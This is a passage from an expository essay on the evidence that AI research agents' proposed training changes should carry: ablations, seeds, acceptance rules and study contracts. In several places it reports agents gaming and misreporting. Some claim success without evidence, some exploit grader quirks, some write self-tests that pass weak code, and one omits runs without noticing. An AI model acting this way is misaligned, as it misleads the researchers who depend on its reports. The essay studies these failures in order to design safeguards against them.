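| Everything else | 0.70 | 0.074 |

The run in the second row produces M by other means, and the run in the third keeps most of the change but blocks M. Both results are evidence against growth as the cause. The figures do not show how much each part contributes, because the two separate rises add up to 0.077, more than the 0.058 rise from the whole. The run in the third row also triggered gradient clipping on about a third of its steps, which may have affected its loss.

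A change can help through several mechanisms at once. At an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003, where both explanations predict no gain, Rybakov and colleagues found a perplexity of 10.84 with normalization and 11.19 without it. The cap matched normalization's stability but not its improvement in perplexity, which was 11.24 with the cap. This suggests that normalization has a second benefit unrelated to preventing divergence. However, the logits may never have come near 50 at this learning rate, in which case the cap did almost nothing. Recording the largest logits would show whether they came close enough for the cap to matter.

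This second benefit, whatever it is, may not last as models grow. Tao and colleagues found that normalization lowered the validation loss by 0.09 at 190 million weights and by 0.02 at 370 million. From 760 million to 7 billion weights, it changed the loss by at most 0.01 in either direction. The risk of divergence at a given learning rate, however, grows with model size. An engineer who tested only small models at ordinary learning rates would therefore see an improvement in loss that disappears in larger models, and would miss the protection against divergence, which becomes more important.

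### Writing the prediction down first

A result can be interpreted in so many ways that someone who has already seen it can nearly always find a reason that fits. If the capped run had diverged, for example, a defender of the size explanation could have said that 50 was too high. Writing the prediction down beforehand removes that option. A useful prediction specifies M and how to measure it, the runs, the expected direction and rough size of each effect, and a result that would make the researcher abandon the stated reason.

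*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends preregistering studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. It warns of problems familiar from psychology, such as stopping an experiment when the result looks good or switching to a different outcome afterwards. It still allows researchers to explore. An unexpected result can suggest a good reason for a change, but testing that reason requires a new prediction and new runs.

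Recording the reason for a change is not enough if the decision to keep the change doesn't depend on that reason. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied recorded its motivation before each of about 100 experiments, but changes were kept based on accuracy alone. A change that worked for some other reason was still kept, with the original motivation beside it in the log. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a system that enforces one change at a time, which helps attribute a gain to a particular change. But the system marks a hypothesis as supported when the gain reaches a target, so it can also treat a better score as evidence for the stated reason.

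*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) offers a stricter procedure for studying agents that repair faults in large computer systems. Before any run, the researchers write a table of what they will do after a positive, mixed or null result. The system also compares the explanation an agent gives partway through a repair with its final diagnosis. If the two differ, it labels the case inconclusive, even when the repair worked. This lowers agents' scores because a successful repair no longer earns full credit by itself.

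### Agents that try to refute their own claims

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should also look for ways their own claims could fail. They say scientists have always known they should do this, but serious attempts at refutation took too much time. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily. They would therefore treat a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it.

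In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey, one told to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other told to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 extra units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant link (p = 0.855). The first agent's estimate lies inside the second's confidence interval, so the results conflict less than the conclusions do, but someone who saw only one of the reports would not know that.

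Fa and Culjak focus mainly on observational data, where an agent cannot run a new experiment. They consider software safer because a program has to run and pass its tests. Model training falls in between, because an agent can run new experiments, but measuring the loss only tests whether the change improves the model. The stated reason for the improvement can be wrong even when every test passes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that independent checks for confounding in experiments designed by agents are nearly absent.

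It is fair to object that these tests take a lot of computation. Most of the runs in the table above require training a model with several seeds, whereas reanalyzing a survey takes little computation, so the argument that refutation takes almost none doesn't apply to most of these tests. The first test needs no extra training runs, because an agent can record M during runs it already needs for the ablation.

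A more serious objection is that agents may find contrary evidence and ignore it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used one of them to label the reasoning, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

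Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind the correct answers to biology questions. Claude agents noticed that it was missing but mostly kept their answers, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Lee and colleagues saw agents accept results as satisfactory despite evidence to the contrary. However, agents in the CRUX evaluations dropped their most attractive claims when the data contradicted them, so agents can act on a refutation at least sometimes.

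Instructions may help an agent test its stated reason for a change, but their effect is limited. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between answering a question about how a hypothesis could be wrong and habitually asking it. A workflow can make up for the missing habit by prompting the agent with the question every time. But it can't ensure that the agent chooses a hard test, and passing an easy test adds little support for the reason. A person, or a second agent that gets credit for disproving claims, could choose the test instead.

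Refutations can also be wrong. When Kimi K3 tried a more exact version of Muon's equalization, the loss rose by an amount that two seeds of the same recipe could easily differ by. Dropping a correct reason after one unlucky run is the same mistake as keeping a useless change after one lucky run, so an attempted refutation needs as many seeds as a claimed gain.

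## What evidence an AI-proposed change should carry

Research agents propose hundreds of changes, and testing an agent's explanation for why a change works can take more training runs than finding the change did. People deciding which changes to keep must therefore choose how much evidence to require. They could ask only for a reliable gain, ask the agent to also show which parts of the change produce it, or go further and ask for tests of the explanation.

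### Three standards of evidence

The argument for requiring only a reliable gain is that a better model is useful whether or not anyone knows why it is better. Runs used for ablations could also go toward finding the next improvement. Karpathy's autoresearch supports this view. According to Fortune (2026), the changes his agent found on a small language model also sped up training of a larger one. Requiring only a reliable gain also takes the least compute. Testing the old and new recipes with eight seeds each takes 16 runs.

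However, a gain that is reliable in the setting where an agent found it can disappear in other settings. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The researchers' explanation, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), is that agents tend to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and datasets they work with.

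Finding which parts of a change produce the gain gives a simpler recipe and lets people reuse the parts that work. Every useless part adds code to maintain and may interfere with later changes. The ablations usually take tens or hundreds of extra runs.

Testing why a change works helps people predict when it will fail. Work on query-key normalization, for example, separated the method's protection against divergence from a reduction in loss that gets smaller as models grow. But these tests require someone to think of rival explanations and design experiments that distinguish them, and the results may not settle the question, as the dispute over batch normalization shows.

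The evidence should match what the agent claims and how people will use the change. An agent that reports a gain and labels its explanation a guess has been honest, and that evidence may be enough if the change is for a single model. Testing the explanation is most worthwhile when people plan to use the change at a model size or on data where they can't try it first.

### Gains too small to detect

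Even the first standard is hard to meet when the gain is small. Suppose one run's score has a standard deviation of s, and the new recipe is truly better by Δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs this many runs:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × s²

Eight runs of each recipe can detect a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, and three runs about 2.3. In the speedrun, eight runs can therefore reliably detect a change that saves about 15 steps.

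*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions and tools while the model's weights stay fixed. In 171 published results, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Detecting a lead of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

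Noise also misleads an agent during its search. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 candidate sets of instructions and compared pairs of them by a single trial. The winner was truly better 49.7% of the time, about what chance would give. In 16 complete searches, the agents' recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but fresh tests put the true change between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

Large gains need a different check. In 27 cases with a reported gain of more than three points, Zeng and colleagues added just one sentence from the improved instructions to the original agent. That sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain, usually by exploiting a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

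These agents did not train models, so the percentages may not apply to changes in training code. The formula does apply, and so does the method of keeping one part and dropping the rest, which takes far fewer runs than a full set of ablations.

### The cost of testing nine parts

Suppose an agent submits a recipe with nine new parts and trains every version on eight seeds:

| Test | Versions | Runs |
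|---|---|---|
| Full recipe and each leave-one-out version | 10 | 80 |
| Every combination | 512 | 4,096 |

The baseline adds eight runs to the first row. If the agent also tries five learning rates for each version, 80 runs become 400.

Leave-one-out ablation is practical, but it makes redundant parts look useless. Training one more version without any of the apparently useless parts takes eight runs and would reveal the redundancy.

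Removing a part can also break another part that depends on it. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a new data representation and a training objective that uses it. The objective is meaningless without the representation, so a leave-one-out test that removes the representation measures the loss of both. The system has the agent record what each part should achieve and which other parts it needs. It then compares the representation plus the objective with the representation alone, and judges the representation by whether it has the property the objective needs. When parts work only in combination, it tests them as a group.

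DAGLoop averaged 0.646 on 36 research tasks, compared with 0.583 for another agent system using the same model, GLM-5.2. The systems differ in more than how they plan ablations, so this result doesn't show that ablation planning caused the gain. Figures in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imply that GLM-5.2 scored about 0.68 with ordinary agent software on 36 tasks from the same collection, though the test conditions may have differed.

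A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to study four components of an agent, testing the eight of 16 combinations that include none, two or all four of them. Each component is present in half of the eight, and its average effect can be estimated separately from the interaction between any two components.

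For nine parts, a standard fractional design has 32 versions. With one seed each, it compares 16 runs that include a part with 16 that don't. This is more precise than leave-one-out with eight seeds per version, which compares eight runs with eight and takes 80 in total. However, the fractional design can't distinguish the effects of some pairs of parts from those of others. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes designs that can, but the standard one for nine parts has 128 versions. Fractional designs also average over incomplete recipes, some of which may fail to train at the shared settings. Leave-one-out is therefore better for deciding what to delete from a finished recipe, and a fractional design is better for finding parts that overlap.

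### Evidence for four kinds of change

The numbers in this table are inferences from the cases in earlier sections, especially the speedrun's eight-seed rule, and not published standards.

| Change | Seeds and baseline | Ablations | Scale check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperparameter | Eight new seeds for the old and new values | None beyond this comparison | One larger model |
| Architecture edit | Eight new seeds, with both recipes tuned equally | Remove the edit, then replace it with a plain part of the same size | Two larger models |
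| Recipe with many parts | The same | Leave-one-out, then remove all apparently useless parts together | Baseline and full recipe on a larger model |
| Change too costly to repeat at full scale | At least three seeds at each small size, with equal tuning | Small models only | A written forecast, then one full-scale run |

For a hyperparameter change, the main danger is that the agent tried many values and reported the luckiest, so the change should be tested on new seeds. The best value may also depend on the task. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied gained 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 by removing drop-path, which randomly skips layers during training. Removing it from a larger network on CIFAR-100 lowered the score by 0.60 points. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each setting worked best and retesting it when those conditions change.

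An architecture edit often changes the number of weights. *NanoResearch* (2026) tells agents to include a version with a matching number of weights when removing a part would change the network's capacity substantially. The results of *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) suggest another useful control, an agent that may only tune hyperparameters. In that study, such an agent did better on SMILES, a text notation for molecules, than one that could also edit the architecture. Without that comparison, people might credit an architecture search for a gain when tuning alone would have produced a larger one.

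*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends evaluating recipes with many parts through either leave-one-out ablations or adding parts one at a time, along with a test on data not used in the design. *NanoResearch* tells agents never to combine several changes in one ablation. This is sensible for a first round, but it rules out removing several parts together, which exposes redundant ones.

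When a change takes too much compute to test repeatedly, small models have to provide most of the evidence. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training datasets using three seeds. The ranking of models with 150 million weights predicted the better dataset for a billion-weight model in about 80% of comparisons. That accuracy may be acceptable for deciding what to try next, but it doesn't establish a gain at full size. *DataDecide* also found that in small experiments, the probability a model gives to answers is a better guide than whether it answers correctly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests checking a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio before using it for such decisions.

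An AI-proposed change should include a forecast of its full-scale result, written before the run. This recommendation is an inference from Wortsman's successful prediction that a larger model would diverge. A single full-scale run can show that a precise forecast was wrong, even though it can't measure seed noise.

### Accepting changes on a reused benchmark

An agent that tests hundreds of changes needs a rule for deciding which to keep. The usual rule is to keep any change that raises the score, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter one. Its test compares the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions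 that only the new version gets right. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter when the test stops.

ZayxShawn tried both rules on small language models that edited their own prompts. When one real improvement was available, the usual rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them were false, meaning they did not help on fresh questions. PACE accepted only the real one. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were false. PACE accepted almost none. But the 5% limit applies to each decision, so testing 700 useless changes could still produce 35 false acceptances.

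PACE's guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that learns from earlier scores on the same questions and gradually fits its changes to them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule called REUSE. Under this rule, the agent learns only which candidate won, if any, and a change needs stronger evidence as the number of possible past decisions grows. The chance of even one false acceptance in the whole search stays below 5%.

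The rules were tested on a program that classifies forest types. Each search had 200 rounds, with up to eight candidate changes per round, and reused the same 2,000 test examples. A change counted as a false improvement if it didn't help on 50,000 other examples.

| Rule | Changes accepted per search | False changes in 30 searches | Final improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate that raises the score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
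| Elite, a form of evolutionary search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| A test like PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% error limit divided among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The simplest rule produced as much improvement as REUSE, so either would suit people who care only about the final score. The advantage of REUSE was that all of the roughly three changes it accepted were real improvements, whereas about 19% of the 13 changes accepted by the simplest rule, or two to three of them, were useless or harmful.

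The strict rule can miss small gains. Sun and colleagues give the smallest improvement that it can reliably detect as:

Δ_min = √(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of test examples, d is the share on which the old and new versions differ in outcome, and δ is the error allowance for that comparison. If d is 10%, the smallest detectable improvement is 2.7 points in the first round and 6.0 points by round 100, after three accepted changes. REUSE did well on this task because a few large improvements, averaging about two points each, were available. It would probably reject most of the small savings that make up a speedrun record.

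Both rules also apply to a finished system. If the change is to a training recipe, they can show that one trained model beats another, but showing that one recipe beats another requires training with more seeds.

### Evidence gates and study contracts

Acceptance rules rely on the agent having run the experiment it describes. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system that checks this automatically with two gates. Before a run, the first gate rejects any plan that doesn't name the evidence it will produce. After the run, the second gate looks up the run's identifier in a separate log and checks that the run finished and the promised files exist. It can also check that a metric falls within a stated range.

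With prompts alone, an agent claimed success on all eight test tasks without evidence for any of them. With only the second gate, two of the eight tasks failed verification. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. Eight tasks are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The gates also don't test whether the evidence supports the claim. If an agent attached the baseline's run to a claim about its new method, the misattributed number could pass because the run would still exist, have finished and have its files.

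Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a study contract that a person approves before the agent starts. It fixes the question, data, versions to compare, metrics, expected runs and the evidence that each claim needs. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24. Such a list would have exposed the four runs that Claude Fable 5 never started and that its own check missed. The agent can still change its plan if it follows the contract's rules for doing so.

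Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight study packages. A program with access to the approved plans caught all eight and raised no false alarms on the correct versions. Eighteen AI judges without the full plans flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases they reviewed. Nearly all the judges noticed contradictions, such as unequal training budgets, but only one noticed that a required results file was missing. The comparison illustrates why a reviewer needs the original plan to notice what is missing. It doesn't show that the program is a better reviewer, because the program also had a rule written for each fault.

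### Ablations chosen by the agent

Agents can run ablations well but are less good at choosing them. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gave language models the method sections of 83 papers and asked which ablations to run. In a second task, the models read 350 conference submissions and had to find the missing ablations that reviewers had requested. The best system, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the authors' and reviewers' ablations on average. Ten doctoral students each did the first task for one paper. They scored 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4, on a measure that combines how many of the paper's ablations they found with how many of their proposals matched one.

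Newer models may do better. The scoring also penalizes good ideas that the authors didn't have, but this probably explains little of the gap. When Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, only seven were valuable additions to the authors' lists.

The models were better at proposing to remove a part than to replace it, and they often varied a hyperparameter when replacing the part would have been more informative. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent never proposed a check with several seeds, although its instructions listed that option.

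Letting an agent write the test as well as the change is riskier. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had agents write programs to play Atari games, along with tests to judge them. GPT-5.5's program scored 7.4 points at Breakout, where a person scores about 30, but got a perfect result on the agent's own tests. The researchers then added a hidden test, from which the agent learned only whether a change was accepted. GPT-5.5's average score rose to 15.2, though it varied widely over three runs. The other five models also did better with the hidden test.

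An agent can therefore supply its own ablations if it doesn't control the score and someone else can add more ablations. The reviewer should add at least one, preferably a substitution, and choose it before seeing the agent's ablation results. This advice is an inference from the two studies, since neither tested it on training recipes.

### What a reviewer must be able to rerun

Waks and Glocker recommend that agents export the whole study and not just a paper about it. For a training change, the cases suggest that the package should include:

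- One program that can train the baseline, the full recipe and every ablation, with a switch for each part. *NanoResearch* recommends switches because separate scripts can drift apart unnoticed.
- The data version, seeds and final settings, and a count of how many settings the agent tried for each recipe.
- A record of every run, including failures and repeats, with a link from each reported number to its run. A provenance checker like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues built can then trace the numbers.
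- Any prediction about the reason for the gain, with the date when the agent wrote it down.
- The existing methods that the agent started from. Rerunning the code can't reveal these, and Li and colleagues judged only three of 252 top agent solutions to be novel approaches.

A reviewer can test both the gain and the main attribution claim in the nine-part example without repeating all 80 runs. Training the baseline, the full recipe and the recipe without the part the agent credits most, each on eight new seeds, takes 24 runs. If that is still too many, the reviewer can start by training the baseline at a few other learning rates, which would have exposed the poorly tuned AdamW baselines.
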